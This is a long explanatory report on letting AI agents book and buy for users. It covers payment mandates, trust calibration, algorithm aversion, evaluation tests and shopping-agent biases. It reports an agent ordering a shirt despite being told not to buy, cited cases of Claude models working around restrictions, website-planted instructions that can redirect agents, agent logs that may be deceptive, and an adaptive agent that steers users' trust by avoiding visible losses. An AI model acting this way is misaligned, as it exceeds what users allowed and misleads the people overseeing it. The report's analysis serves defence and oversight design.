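Choosing the right tariff was difficult. The standard tariff was 15 pence per kilowatt-hour. The riskiest alternative charged 3 pence for electricity covered by wind power and 23 pence for the rest, so it was cheaper only if wind covered more than 40% of what the household used. A household that used 10 kilowatt-hours in a day would pay 30 pence if wind covered all of it and £2.30 if wind covered none, compared with £1.50 on the standard tariff. The agent predicted that each household would use as much electricity the next day as it had used that day. This forecast could be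 wrong if, for example, friends came to dinner, but users could correct it.

A second, longer trial used a revised prototype. Across the two trials, some people willingly handed control to the agent, and most kept interacting with it regularly despite its mistakes. They also took responsibility when an automatic switch turned out badly. Alan and colleagues link both results to the freedom to change modes. They contrast this with earlier research on a learning thermostat, whose users interacted with it less and less and missed chances to save energy.

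People who can change the mode have a reason to keep paying attention. The sense of responsibility is a more mixed result, because users who blame themselves for the agent's mistakes may not report them or ask for a better agent. People may also be more willing to use an algorithm they can adjust, but the trials did not compare Tariff Agent with a single-mode version. A bad tariff also lasted only a day and cost pence, so the results may not apply to a €420 room.

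In *It is too Hot*, Alan, Shann and colleagues tested three smart thermostat designs in 30 UK households for a month. The thermostats adjusted the heating to each household's preferences and to real-time electricity prices, so a poor decision could leave someone cold or cost them money.

Verame drew on the tariff trials and then studied a form of delegation that needs no software. Subscribers to a vegetable box scheme let a company choose their vegetables. Verame's diary study followed existing subscribers and people who joined for the research. They needed a good reason to hand over the choice, a way to fit the vegetables into their normal cooking, and some limits on what the company could decide. Designers of agents can easily overlook the need to fit results into daily life. A traveller may be glad to let an agent pick the hotel, but only if it does so early enough for them to tell a colleague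 where to meet.

### How a payment protocol carries the user's limits

The hotel and the card company can't see a spending limit in the agent's own settings. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) gives them a signed copy of the limits that concern them. Google released version 0.2 on 28 April 2026, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*. This version added support for payments that an agent makes while its user is away. Google also handed the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for signing in without passwords.

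AP2 records the user's permission in digital documents called mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay. Both start as *open* mandates, which contain limits, and become *closed* when they refer to one particular purchase. In the hotel example, the steps would be:

1. The agent repeats back what it thinks the traveller wants and draws up open mandates. These might allow Hotel A or B, one booking and a total of up to €450.
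2. The traveller reads the mandates on a "trusted surface", a screen that may not be run by a language model, and signs them, for example with a fingerprint.
3. The agent chooses Hotel B, and the hotel sends back a signed offer for the room.
4. The agent signs closed mandates for that offer with its own digital key. The open mandates name this key, so another agent can't use them.
5. The card provider checks the payment against the traveller's limits and issues a payment token. The hotel checks the room, and its payment processor checks that the payment belongs to this booking.
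6. The hotel and the processor send signed receipts.

If the traveller is available during the purchase, they can see and sign the final offer themselves. A merchant that isn't sure what an absent user wants can insist that the user come back and confirm.

Old permissions are less of a problem under these rules. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the agent has had enough time to finish the task, and an example mandate in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lasts one hour. The agent also can't present an open mandate for another purchase unless the previous attempt failed, which should prevent it from booking two rooms.

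The limits protect the traveller only as far as the mandate reflects what they want. According to Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained*, payment mandates can restrict the budget, the recipients, the payment methods and the dates on which the agent may pay. The standard limits for checkout cover merchants and items. Developers can add other kinds, such as a maximum walking time, but every company that checks the mandate would need software that can process them. AP2 doesn't specify how an agent turns a request into a mandate. If the agent lists Hotel C by mistake and the traveller signs without reading, Hotel C will pass every later check.

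### The shirt the agent was told not to buy

Stuff's *An AI agent spent your money. Can anyone prove you authorised it?* (2026) describes a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway, and the user disputes the charge.

The retailer has an order from the user's account, the agent's provider has the user's instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the task. The retailer accepted the order because the agent presented a valid access token. The user may have approved that access weeks earlier for a different purchase, and the retailer had no way to know about today's instruction.

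To prove what the user authorised, the companies would need five things:

1. A verifiable link between the user's account, the particular agent at that time, and the task.
2. Limits for this task alone.
3. A way to connect the records of every company involved in the transaction.
4. A check before each action.
5. Records that make later changes detectable.

With these in place, the agent's provider would turn the request into limits that other companies' software can apply, such as searching for no more than 15 minutes, buying nothing and giving no other agent the power to buy. The user would approve these limits before the search began. The provider would also keep the user's original words so investigators could check whether it had translated them correctly.

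A random reference number would then accompany every request the agent made. At the checkout, the retailer's software would look up the limits for that task, find the ban on buying and refuse the order, even though the access token was valid. The user would get a short message saying that the retailer had blocked the agent's attempt to buy a shirt. The reference number should expire quickly, because companies could otherwise use it to track someone across services.

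AP2 provides several of these pieces. A user who only wanted a search would not have signed a mandate, so a retailer that requires one would refuse the sale. But the agent could still buy the shirt from a retailer that accepts the old token and a stored card. AP2 also doesn't specify how long companies must keep their records or who bears the loss.

The AI AGENT Act, a US Senate bill introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records of their actions. But it would not expressly require a chain of evidence connecting different companies' records, which is what the user with the unwanted shirt needs.

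### Why the limits should sit outside the model

The instruction not to buy failed because nothing but the agent itself enforced it. A language model reads such an instruction together with the rest of the request and any text it finds on websites. It may misunderstand the limit, lose track of it during a long task, or follow a contradictory instruction planted on a website. It may also understand the limit but try to get around it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude models sometimes worked around restrictions, with minimal real-world impact.

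A check outside the model doesn't depend on the model's reasoning. Three nights at Hotel C cost €540, so a payment card with a €450 limit will decline the booking however well the agent argues for it. AP2 applies this principle by treating the agent as a potential attacker. It requires all checks to run in deterministic code, which always gives the same result for the same input.

The traveller should still tell the agent about the limit. Otherwise it may spend time comparing hotels that cost more than the card allows. Some requirements, such as a quiet room, can't be enforced from outside because no card company can check them. The agent also needs to know that if a payment fails, it should report the problem rather than try another card. If it tries to pay €540 after being told to stay under €450, the traveller should hear about it even though no money left the account.

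An outside limit covers only the routes it controls. A €450 limit on one card won't stop the agent from spending more if the travel site has also stored the traveller's company card and the agent can select it. When setting a limit, the user or developer should look for every way the agent could pay and remove the ones it doesn't need.

If the stop button only sends the agent a message, it works only if the agent reads the message and obeys it. A better button also cancels the agent's access tokens and blocks its card, so the agent can't make another purchase even if it ignores the message. Stopping the agent can leave a task half finished. An agent that is moving the traveller from Hotel B to Hotel A, for example, may have booked A but not yet cancelled B. The software should then show the traveller which steps the agent completed, while there is still time to cancel one of the rooms.

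## Showing what the agent is doing and keeping trust in line with performance

Spending caps and a stop button limit the damage an agent can do, but the traveller still has to decide how closely to check its work. They need to check some bookings to catch mistakes, but checking all of them wastes the time the agent was supposed to save. How much to check depends on how often the agent is wrong, which the traveller has to judge from a few bookings and whatever the agent shows them.

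### Trust that matches ability

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. Reliance is the person's actual use of the agent, and it does not always match their trust. For example, someone may trust an agent but still book a hotel room themselves if explaining the trip to it would take longer.

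Trust is appropriate when it matches what the system can do, so that people rely on the system where it performs well and check it elsewhere. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's ability. For example, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, is trust that falls short of the system's ability. Operators in some paper mills, for example, rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

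A person's trust in an agent can match its average reliability and still be too high or too low for particular tasks. Suppose an agent gets 95% of flights right but only 75% of hotels, and the traveller treats it as 85% reliable at everything. They will check the flights too carefully and the hotels too little. In Lee and See's terms, this trust lacks functional specificity, because it doesn't distinguish between the agent's tasks. Trust should also change when the agent does, for example after its provider replaces the underlying model.

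People base their trust in a system on its past performance, how it works, and the purpose its designers intended. A traveller who knows only that the last four bookings went well is relying on performance alone, and one bad hotel can undo that trust. According to Lee and See, trust is less fragile when it also rests on understanding the agent's purpose. For a booking agent, that would include knowing whether its provider earns more from expensive rooms.

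### Recognising overtrust and undertrust

A traveller who overtrusts an agent might approve bookings without checking the dates, or give it the company card after two good trips. One who undertrusts it might repeat every search by hand, or refuse to let it book anything even after 50 good suggestions. But someone who approves everything may just have an excellent agent, so researchers need to know which proposals are right to tell whether trust is misplaced. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, which planted errors in some plans, people showed both problems, rejecting many correct plans and accepting many flawed ones.

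People who are inclined to trust don't necessarily trust too much. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation noticed 53.4% of its failures, while people who scored low noticed 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that people who trust readily may also be better at adjusting their trust, but say this needs more research.

### Algorithm aversion

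People often abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if they make more mistakes themselves. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) showed this in five studies with about 2,400 people. In the first, 361 participants and a statistical model used the same application data to predict how successful past business students had been.

Before the main task, one group made predictions for 15 students and saw the true results. Another group saw the model's predictions and the results, a third saw both sets of predictions, and a fourth skipped this stage. All participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own predictions or the model's for ten more students.

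People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. Average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among those who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. People's confidence in themselves did not fall significantly after they saw their own errors, although these were larger than the model's.

Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of predictions saw the model predict better than the human. Even these people were less likely to choose the model than people who had not seen its results, and the difference was statistically significant in three of the four studies that allowed the comparison. In another task, about airline passengers, people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's, but seeing the model's results still made them less likely to choose it.

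A good hotel agent would soon run into the same problem. If it gets 90% of bookings right, there is a 41% chance that at least one of the first five will be wrong. Suppose the traveller gets only 80% right without help. One bad booking in five is only 1.25 times as likely at 80% accuracy as at 90%, so it is very weak evidence that the traveller should take over again.

### A small amount of control

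Algorithm aversion falls sharply when people can change the result. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, had 288 people predict how 20 school students ranked on a mathematics test. They told participants that a model's predictions were off by an average of 17.5 percentiles, and paid them up to $5 for accurate predictions. Three of the four groups had to choose between the model's predictions and their own, under different conditions.

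| What people could do if they chose the model | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Use its predictions unchanged | 32% |
| Adjust every prediction by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |
| Replace 10 of the 20 predictions | 73% |

People who could adjust every prediction changed the predictions by less than 5 percentiles on average, about half of what the rules allowed. As Dietvorst and colleagues expected, the groups with some control predicted more accurately than the group without it, mostly because more people in those groups used the model. In a second study, the size of the permitted adjustment made little difference to people's choices. People seemed to want some control over the result, but not necessarily a lot.

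A hotel agent could offer similar control by letting the traveller swap its choice for one of two runners-up. This should work better for hotels than for test scores. People often make a forecast worse when they adjust it, but a traveller who replaces Hotel B with Hotel A also shows the agent something about their preferences.

However, control makes people more willing to use bad advice as well as good. In a supplementary study, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were also more willing to use predictions from an earlier participant, who was not an expert, when they could modify those predictions. A swap button may therefore raise trust in an agent that doesn't deserve it.

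Outcome control lets people change an algorithm's result after it is produced, while process control lets them influence how the algorithm works. A 2023 paper by Lingwei Cheng and Alexandra Chouldechova compares the two, and *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) cites it for one of the main remedies for algorithm aversion, letting people choose the training algorithm. A traveller might similarly choose between an agent that follows written rules and one that learns from past bookings.

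### When people prefer the algorithm

Other researchers have found the opposite of algorithm aversion. Wheeler and colleagues summarise this research as showing that people give an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore called this "algorithm appreciation" in the title of a 2019 paper.

Differences in people's experience and in the type of task help to reconcile the findings. In the 2015 studies, most people who knew nothing about the model's performance chose it, and aversion appeared once people had seen it err. Wheeler and colleagues cite research showing that people rely less on algorithms for tasks they see as subjective, and that some patients resist medical AI because they fear it will overlook what is unusual about them. Choosing a hotel involves both facts, such as the distance to the venue, and matters of taste, such as the charm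 of a guesthouse.

The form of the choice probably matters as well, because someone who receives advice can move part of the way towards it, while participants in the 2015 studies had to decide in advance whether to use all of the model's predictions or none. People may also be more reluctant to let an algorithm replace their own judgement than a stranger's. Participants were more likely to choose the model when the alternative was another participant's predictions rather than their own, although this comparison is between separate studies.

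The same traveller could easily trust a new agent too much, then too little after it first picks a bad hotel. Warning people about mistakes at the start is honest, but it may not be enough to keep them using a good system. Participants in the 2016 study knew the model's average error before they decided, and only 32% chose to use it when they couldn't change its predictions.

### Showing the plan

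An agent can show its plan before it acts, which gives the user a chance to catch mistakes. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and six everyday tasks, including booking flights and repaying a credit card debt. The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI model, and acted only in a simulation. It wrote a plan in numbered steps, then turned each main step into an action.

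The researchers divided participants into four groups. One could edit the plan, another could check and correct each action, a third could do both, and the fourth could do neither. Three of the six original plans were correct and three were flawed. Participants said whether they trusted the plan, and later the actions, to produce the right result. The researchers counted trust as calibrated if someone trusted a correct plan or distrusted a flawed one.

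Some flaws were hard to see. The agent could carry out only one action per main step, so if a step described two, it might skip one. For example, "cancel Hotel B and book Hotel A" sounds sensible, but such an agent might cancel B and book nothing. The tutorial explained this rule to participants, but a user who read the plan for its general sense could still miss the problem.

Involving users helped fix flawed plans and wrong actions, which improved the results, but it did not make their trust more accurate. He et al. suggest that plausible plans misled people into trusting the agent when it was wrong. Taking part also required a lot of mental effort and lowered people's confidence in their decisions, and in some tasks users made the plan worse.

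GPT-3.5-turbo is far behind the models of December 2026, and nobody's money was at stake. Newer agents should make fewer planning errors, but their plans are also likely to read well even when wrong. A useful plan therefore needs details the traveller can check against what they know, such as "Arrive Tuesday 9 March, leave Friday 12 March, pay €420". "Find a suitable hotel and complete the booking" would look just as reasonable if the agent had the wrong dates.

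### Reasons and confidence

An agent can also explain its choice by stating the trade-off. If it says "Hotel B costs €40 a night less than Hotel C, and the walk is 8 minutes longer", a traveller with a bad knee can object to the walk, whereas "Hotel B best matches your preferences" would give them nothing to check.

But explanations can persuade people without helping them. Wheeler and colleagues cite research in which explanations made people rely more on an AI's recommendations without making their joint decisions more accurate, especially when people followed wrong advice. Earlier studies reviewed by He and colleagues had inconsistent results. Explanations reduced overreliance in some settings and underreliance in others, and they can leave people thinking they understand a system better than they do.

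Another approach is to make people think before they accept an answer, for instance by asking which hotel they would pick before showing them the agent's choice. Such features can reduce overreliance, but Wheeler and colleagues note that people find them less convenient. Using one for every €5 purchase would make little sense, but it could be worthwhile for a non-refundable room, particularly if the agent has low confidence in its choice.

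The preference model already calculates its uncertainty, so the agent can show that too. A message such as "B is probably best for you, but A is close" helps the traveller see which options to compare, provided that the agent's probabilities are accurate. But even accurate probabilities may not lead to better decisions. In an experiment cited by He and colleagues, calibrating people's trust was not enough to improve the decisions they made with an AI's help.

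One reason is that the person also has to know something the AI does not. Suppose an agent is only 60% sure about Hotel B because the listings don't show which rooms face the street. A traveller who has stayed there can settle the question, but one who has only read the same listings would be guessing, and overruling the agent would not improve the choice on average. The agent should say what it is unsure about as well as how unsure it is. "I couldn't find out whether the room is quiet" gives the traveller a fact to look up or a reason to phone the hotel.

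### A record of what the agent did

Some agents work so unobtrusively that people don't know they are there. *Awareness, Training and Trust in Interaction with Adaptive Spam Filters* (Cramer, Evers and colleagues, 2009) reports on 43 people at two research organisations. The researchers watched them deal with email at their own desks, interviewed them and gave them a questionnaire. Some used a filter in the email program Thunderbird that learned from corrections, some had a rule-based filter on their employer's mail server, and some had both.

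The server's filter added a warning to the subject line of suspicious emails, and everyone who had this filter knew it was active. Thunderbird's filter used an icon in the list of messages, a button, and a notice inside the email. Some people overlooked all three, and 29% of those with an active Thunderbird filter did not know it was active. Others worried that additional, invisible filters were deleting messages before they could see them.

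People who misunderstood the filter also taught it badly. Some mistook the spam button for a delete button and used it on legitimate emails they no longer needed, so the filter learned to treat these as spam. Others left borderline spam unmarked because they didn't want to confuse the filter, although these messages would have taught it the most. A traveller could make a similar mistake by not correcting an agent that suggests a nearly right hotel.

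Fifteen participants let a filter label suspicious messages, 22 let it move them to another folder, and four let it delete them. Those who gave the filter more power found it more useful and easier to use, but Cramer and colleagues found no link between this choice and trust. With only four people in the last group, the study could have missed a link. Still, the interviews suggest why trust might not determine how much power people give a filter. People who received email from new clients couldn't risk losing a single message, however good the filter was. In the surveys of imagined agents, trust was the best predictor of willingness to delegate, but those respondents faced no real losses if the agent made a mistake.

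Cramer and colleagues recommend giving users an overview of what a spam filter has done. A hotel agent's overview should list what it booked, what it paid, the cancellation deadline, and the best options it rejected. Travellers need to see the rejected options to discover whether the agent wrongly ruled out a better hotel, just as people need a spam folder to find emails the filter misjudged.

The log should come from the software that carries out the actions, because a language model's own account may be wrong or even deceptive. It also needs to be short enough to read, since the traveller would probably never open a complete list of 300 page visits.

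### A profile the user can edit

An agent can show users a log of what it did on one trip and a profile of the preferences it will use for the next. If users can edit the profile, they can correct the agent before it makes a mistake. Li, Van den Burg and colleagues (2026), all at Amazon, built such a profile for news and books in *Enabling User Agency in Scalable Content Recommendations with Large Language Models*.

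A personal agent, intended to run on the user's own device or in a space reserved for them, builds the profile in four steps:

1. For each article the user opened, a language model suggests interests that might explain the click.
2. The software groups similar interests, and the language model writes one description for each group, such as "Severe Weather and Patterns".
3. The software gives each interest a weight based on the articles the user opened and the ones they ignored.
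4. The language model sees examples that the profile ranked correctly and incorrectly, and rewrites it. The software repeats this up to ten times and keeps the version that best predicts the user's clicks.

The software recommends articles by converting the interests into lists of numbers and looking for articles with similar lists. The sentences on the screen therefore determine the recommendations, whereas editing an explanation written afterwards would not change them.

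Readability did not reduce accuracy. Given one news article that a user opened and one that they ignored, the system ranked the opened one higher about 77% of the time, compared with 72% for the best alternative. For books, the figures were 70% and 67%.

The researchers then edited the profiles of 100 users. After they added an interest in a topic, 88% of users received recommendations on it. After they deleted a topic, 15% still received them, because other interests in the profile overlapped with it. The researchers give no figures for these profiles before the edits, so it is hard to tell how much the edits changed the recommendations. They also wrote the edits themselves, and ordinary users might choose less effective words or never open the profile.

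The system also has no way to record a dislike, and deleting an interest doesn't mean "never show me this". This would be a serious problem for a hotel agent. If a traveller deletes "likes lively neighbourhoods" after a sleepless night, the agent could still book a room above a bar because the profile says "likes short walks". The traveller needs to be able to write "no rooms above bars" and have the agent treat it as a firm rule.

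Automatic updates could also undo a user's edits. The software picks the wording that best predicts clicks, so if someone removes celebrity news from their interests to read less of it but still clicks on it, a later update could add it back. An agent should keep the user's own edits separate and ask before changing them.

### Choosing what looks good

In *Modeling Assistant's Autonomy Constraints as a Means for Improving Autonomous Assistant-Agent Design*, Altshuler and Sarne (2018) propose that an agent should sometimes pass over the best choice because of how the user will react to the result. Their argument applies when the user sees only outcomes and can reduce the agent's autonomy after a bad one.

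Suppose a user has €100 to invest in each of two rounds and decides how much the agent may invest. A safe investment always gains 4%. A risky one is equally likely to gain 20% or lose 8%, for an average gain of 6%. The user gives the agent €60 in the first round, then €80 in the second after a gain or €20 after a loss.

| First choice | Expected gain, round 1 | Average amount entrusted, round 2 | Expected gain, round 2 | Total |
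|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | €3.60 | €50 | €3.00 | €6.60 |
| Safe | €2.40 | €80 | €4.80 | €7.20 |

In the second round, the agent takes the risky investment in both cases, since no round follows. Starting with the safe investment loses €1.20 on average in the first round and gains €1.80 in the second. The user ends up better off because the agent avoided a loss that would have scared them away from a good investment.

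Altshuler and Sarne's agent first learned how people react from the choices of 495 players of an investment game. In the main experiment, 679 people each started with $100 of game money and played 20 rounds for a real bonus that depended on how much they accumulated. They saw a chart of the possible returns on eight stocks and the result of each round, but not which stock the agent had picked. The agent took a commission of 0.2% of the money they entrusted to it, even in rounds when it lost money.

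One version of the agent always picked the stock with the highest expected return. The adaptive version gave equal weight to expected return and to the share of their money the user would probably entrust to it next.

| Average share of money entrusted | First set of stocks | More variable stocks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that maximised expected return | 54% | 41% |
| Adaptive agent | 64% | 77% |

The adaptive agent started with safer stocks and moved to riskier ones with higher average returns as people entrusted more to it. Its users made more money on average, and the agent earned more commission. The share of satisfied users roughly doubled with the first set of stocks and at least tripled with the more variable set.

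### Is it acceptable to manage the user's trust?

The best argument for the adaptive agent is that its users ended up richer, and Altshuler and Sarne found no group whose profits suffered. Some users may also have preferred the safer stocks. If a loss upsets someone more than an equal gain pleases them, the stock with the highest average return may not have the highest utility for them. Choosing a safer stock would then fit their preferences better and involve no manipulation.

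But the adaptive agent estimates how much a loss would reduce the money under its control, not how much it would hurt the user. Users can protect themselves by cutting that amount, and the agent picks results that make them less likely to do so. A bad agent could do the same. People would then be judging its skill at avoiding visible failures, and their trust would no longer track the quality of its choices.

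The change in strategy makes this worse. A user who sees ten small gains may entrust more money to the agent because it seems safe, just as it becomes less safe. In Lee and See's terms, the user's trust is out of date. A hotel agent could similarly book reliable chain hotels until the traveller stopped checking, then switch to guesthouses that were better on average but sometimes terrible.

The commission adds a conflict of interest, although it happened to reward the adaptive agent for a strategy that also helped its users. An agent designed only to maximize the amount entrusted to it would keep picking the stock least likely to lose money. Altshuler and Sarne tried this in preliminary experiments, and the returns were poor. The provider would still collect its commission, and users who saw only steady small gains might never learn that they could have earned more.

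The strategy is much easier to defend if the user knows about it. An agent could say, "I'll start with low-risk choices and ask before I try anything riskier." This is an ordinary trial period, which the user can refuse or shorten. Hiding the strategy deprives the user of that choice, whether or not the law requires the provider to disclose it.

Openness might also make the compromise unnecessary. In the two-round example, a user who knew that the risky investment loses half the time might not panic after a loss. If they entrusted €80 in the second round whatever happened in the first, the agent could take the risky investment both times for an expected gain of €8.40, more than either strategy in the table. The experiment didn't test an agent that explained its choices and losses, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit a clear explanation could have achieved.

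## Testing whether the agent chooses well for its user

Testing whether an agent chooses well for its user requires comparing its choices with the user's own. Asking people whether they like the agent isn't enough, because an agent can please its users by avoiding visible losses, as Altshuler and Sarne's did.

### A test on the user's own choices

For the hotel agent, the test could work like this:

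1. Show the traveller 60 pairs of real hotels and record which one they would book in each pair. They should answer before seeing the agent's choice, which might influence theirs.
2. Pick 20 of the pairs at random and hold back those answers. Give the agent the other 40, along with anything else it normally has.
3. A week later, ask the traveller about the 20 held-back pairs again, with the two hotels in the opposite order.
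4. Have the agent choose from the same 20 pairs, several times each and in both orders.
5. Count how often the agent's choice matches the traveller's. Where it doesn't, estimate how much worse off the traveller would be.
6. Score some alternatives on the same pairs, such as "the cheapest hotel within 15 minutes" and an agent set up for a different traveller.

An agent can repeat any answer it has already seen, so only the held-back answers show whether it has learned anything general. Sixty pairs would take about ten minutes at the speed of the participants in Lin and colleagues' pilot studies.

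A test with twenty pairs can detect a bad agent but can't reliably distinguish a good one from an excellent one. If the agent matches 16 of the 20, its long-run match rate could plausibly be from 58% to 92%. A provider can get a more precise figure by pooling many users' results, but the average may hide people whom the agent serves badly.

### The highest score an agent could reach

No agent should match every recorded choice, because people don't always choose the same way twice. Suppose the traveller gives the same answer to a repeated question 80% of the time. Suppose also that they pick the hotel they really favour with probability q, and that their errors on the two occasions are independent. They repeat themselves if they are right both times or wrong both times:

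q² + (1 − q)² = 0.8

The solution is q = (1 + √0.6)/2, or about 0.89. A perfect agent always picks the favoured hotel, so it would match about 89% of the recorded choices.

| How often the user repeats a choice | Best possible agreement |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 95% |
| 80% | 89% |
| 70% | 82% |
| 60% | 72% |
| 50% | 50% |

An agent that matches 80% of this traveller's choices picks the hotel they really prefer about 89% of the time, as long as its mistakes are unrelated to the traveller's.

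The calculation assumes that the traveller is equally consistent on every pair. But they might always give the same answer on 60% of pairs and choose at random on the other 40%. They would still repeat 80% of their choices, but even a perfect agent would match only 80%. With an 80% repeat rate, the ceiling is between 80% and 89%. It is lower still if the traveller remembers some of their first answers, because the repeat rate then overstates their consistency. A score well above the ceiling on a large test suggests that the agent has seen the answers.

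### What the mismatches cost

The agreement rate counts all mistakes equally. Suppose one agent matches the traveller's choice on nine trips out of ten, but on the tenth books a room that is worth €120 a night less to them than the best one. Another agent matches only seven, but each of its three mistakes loses the traveller the equivalent of €9 a night, as booking Hotel A instead of Hotel B does when a minute's walk is worth €3. The average loss over the ten trips is €12 a night with the first agent and €2.70 with the second.

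The tester can get these figures by asking the traveller, "How much cheaper would Hotel A have to be for you to take it over B?" The agent's own preference model shouldn't supply them, because an error in the model would distort both the choice and the score. Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments with bets showed that people's prices can contradict their choices, so the traveller's answers will be rough. They should still be good enough to distinguish a loss of €9 from one of €120.

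### Agents that people helped to build

Most users won't run such a test. They will judge the agent by whether a few of its answers sound right. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) studied how far users can trust that impression, with 12 people in the UK who helped build agents to represent them on home energy.

Each person filled in a survey about their values, personality and home, and GPT-5 turned the answers into a written description. In an interview, the person corrected the description and compared their own answers about three scenarios with the agent's. If the answers differed a lot, the software revised the description using the person's comments and tried again. Afterwards, the person and the agent separately answered questions about five new scenarios.

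Ten of the 12 people strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well, one somewhat agreed, and one strongly disagreed. They had not seen how it answered the new scenarios, where agreement between agent and user ranged from almost none for some people to complete for others.

The agents differed from the people in consistent ways. Some people favoured neither side of a question, but the agents always took one, and they expressed strong opinions more often. When a question asked for a number, the agents' answers clustered around the middle of the scale, while people's varied widely. People gave concrete reasons, such as a sick child who might not be able to get warm, while the agents tended to cite principles such as choice and transparency.

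One scenario proposed charging electric cars more slowly when little renewable power was available. Whenever a person and their agent took opposite sides, the agent was in favour and the person against. People worried they might need the car urgently. The interviews had not covered car charging, so the agents had no specific information about it. A hotel test should likewise include some trips unlike any the traveller has discussed with the agent.

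The agents did best on questions where most people agreed. An agent can get such questions right without knowing anything about its user, which is why the hotel test includes a different traveller's agent. If that agent predicts the traveller's choices as well as the traveller's own agent does, the personal profile adds nothing.

Fell argues that taking part in the design can act as an "overtrust engine" that builds trust while hiding the agent's faults. Participants saw only a few tests, and most ended well because the software revised the description after a mismatch. They could see their own details in the description, which may have made general statements feel personal, as in a psychic reading. People also tend to like things they helped to make. Some participants preferred the agent's answer to their own and changed their view to match, which increases agreement without improving the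 agent. Participants also couldn't see that everyone else's agent was giving much the same answers.

Fell acknowledges that twelve people are too few for statistical conclusions. He also warns that opinions on unfamiliar subjects are unstable, so the later survey isn't a fixed standard of what people want. For example, one person opposed cheaper energy tariffs for struggling households in the interview but was neutral about a related proposal in the survey. The agent followed the interview, so its answer counted as a mismatch. The study didn't repeat questions to check how consistently people answered, so it can't show how closely an agent could be expected to match them. It also had no comparison group with ready-made agents, so it can't show that taking part caused the trust.

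One remedy Fell suggests is to let an agent act only on the kinds of decisions where tests have shown good agreement. A hotel agent that had passed a test on business trips would still ask before booking a family holiday.

### A market where agents did the haggling

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested agents with real belongings and real money. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees told Claude what they wanted to sell and buy, in interviews of less than ten minutes. Each had a budget of $100. Their agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals on the company's Slack without consulting them.

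Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's leading model at the time. In the other two, each participant's agent was equally likely to use Opus 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Only one of the all-Opus markets counted, and its 186 deals were worth just over $4,000.

Opus, the stronger model, got better prices than Haiku. For the same item, it earned sellers an average of $2.68 more and saved buyers $2.45, in markets where the median price was $12. Opus users also completed about two more deals each. In one case, the same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was.

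These differences barely showed in people's ratings. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. Twenty-eight participants had Opus in one of the mixed markets and Haiku in the other, and they ranked the results without knowing how the markets differed. Seventeen preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily be chance (p = 0.345).

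With only 28 people, the ranking could also have missed a real preference for Opus. They were comparing whole bundles of goods, so someone might sensibly prefer the Haiku market because it got them a book they wanted. The participants were volunteers from the company that makes the models, and only 52 of the 69 finished the survey. The evidence that Haiku got worse prices is stronger than the evidence that its users couldn't tell.

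Some participants told their agents to bargain hard. The instruction had no significant effect on whether their items sold or on what they paid as buyers. Their items sold for about $6 more, but almost entirely because they had set higher asking prices. Such an instruction may make users feel well represented, but the choice of model mattered more in this market.

One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned. A test that showed him pairs of snowboards would have scored this as an excellent choice, so a test should also include facts about what the user already has.

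User satisfaction alone is a weak test of an agent. It can show that the traveller hated a hotel, but not that they would have preferred one they never saw or that another agent would have paid less for the same room.

### What shopping agents respond to

Some faults show up only over thousands of choices. To find them, researchers randomly vary details of a product listing and measure how an agent's choices change.

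In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built ACES, a mock online shop that shows an agent eight products in two rows of four. They created 500 versions of the page for each of eight kinds of product, shuffling the positions and varying the tags, prices, ratings and review counts. The agent had to pick a good product for a typical person.

The researchers then fitted a utility formula to the agents' choices, much as an agent does for its user. Each detail of a listing raises or lowers a product's utility U, and the probability that the agent picks product j is

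P(j) = exp(Uⱼ) / Σ exp(Uₖ)

where the sum covers all eight products. For Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" tag adds 1.06 to U, which multiplies the product's odds by 2.9. Odds of 1 to 9, or 10%, become 2.9 to 9, or 24%. The table applies the same calculation to other changes, always for a product that starts with a 10% chance.

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
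|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" tag | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Price lower by 10% | 11.6% | 11.6% | 12.3% |
| Top row instead of bottom row | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |

For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving an item to the top row offset roughly a doubling of its price. In a shop like this, they would be about as likely to pick a €140 room in the top row as an identical €70 room in the bottom row. Telling the agents to ignore position did little to reduce the effect, and position still mattered when they received a plain list of data instead of a web page.

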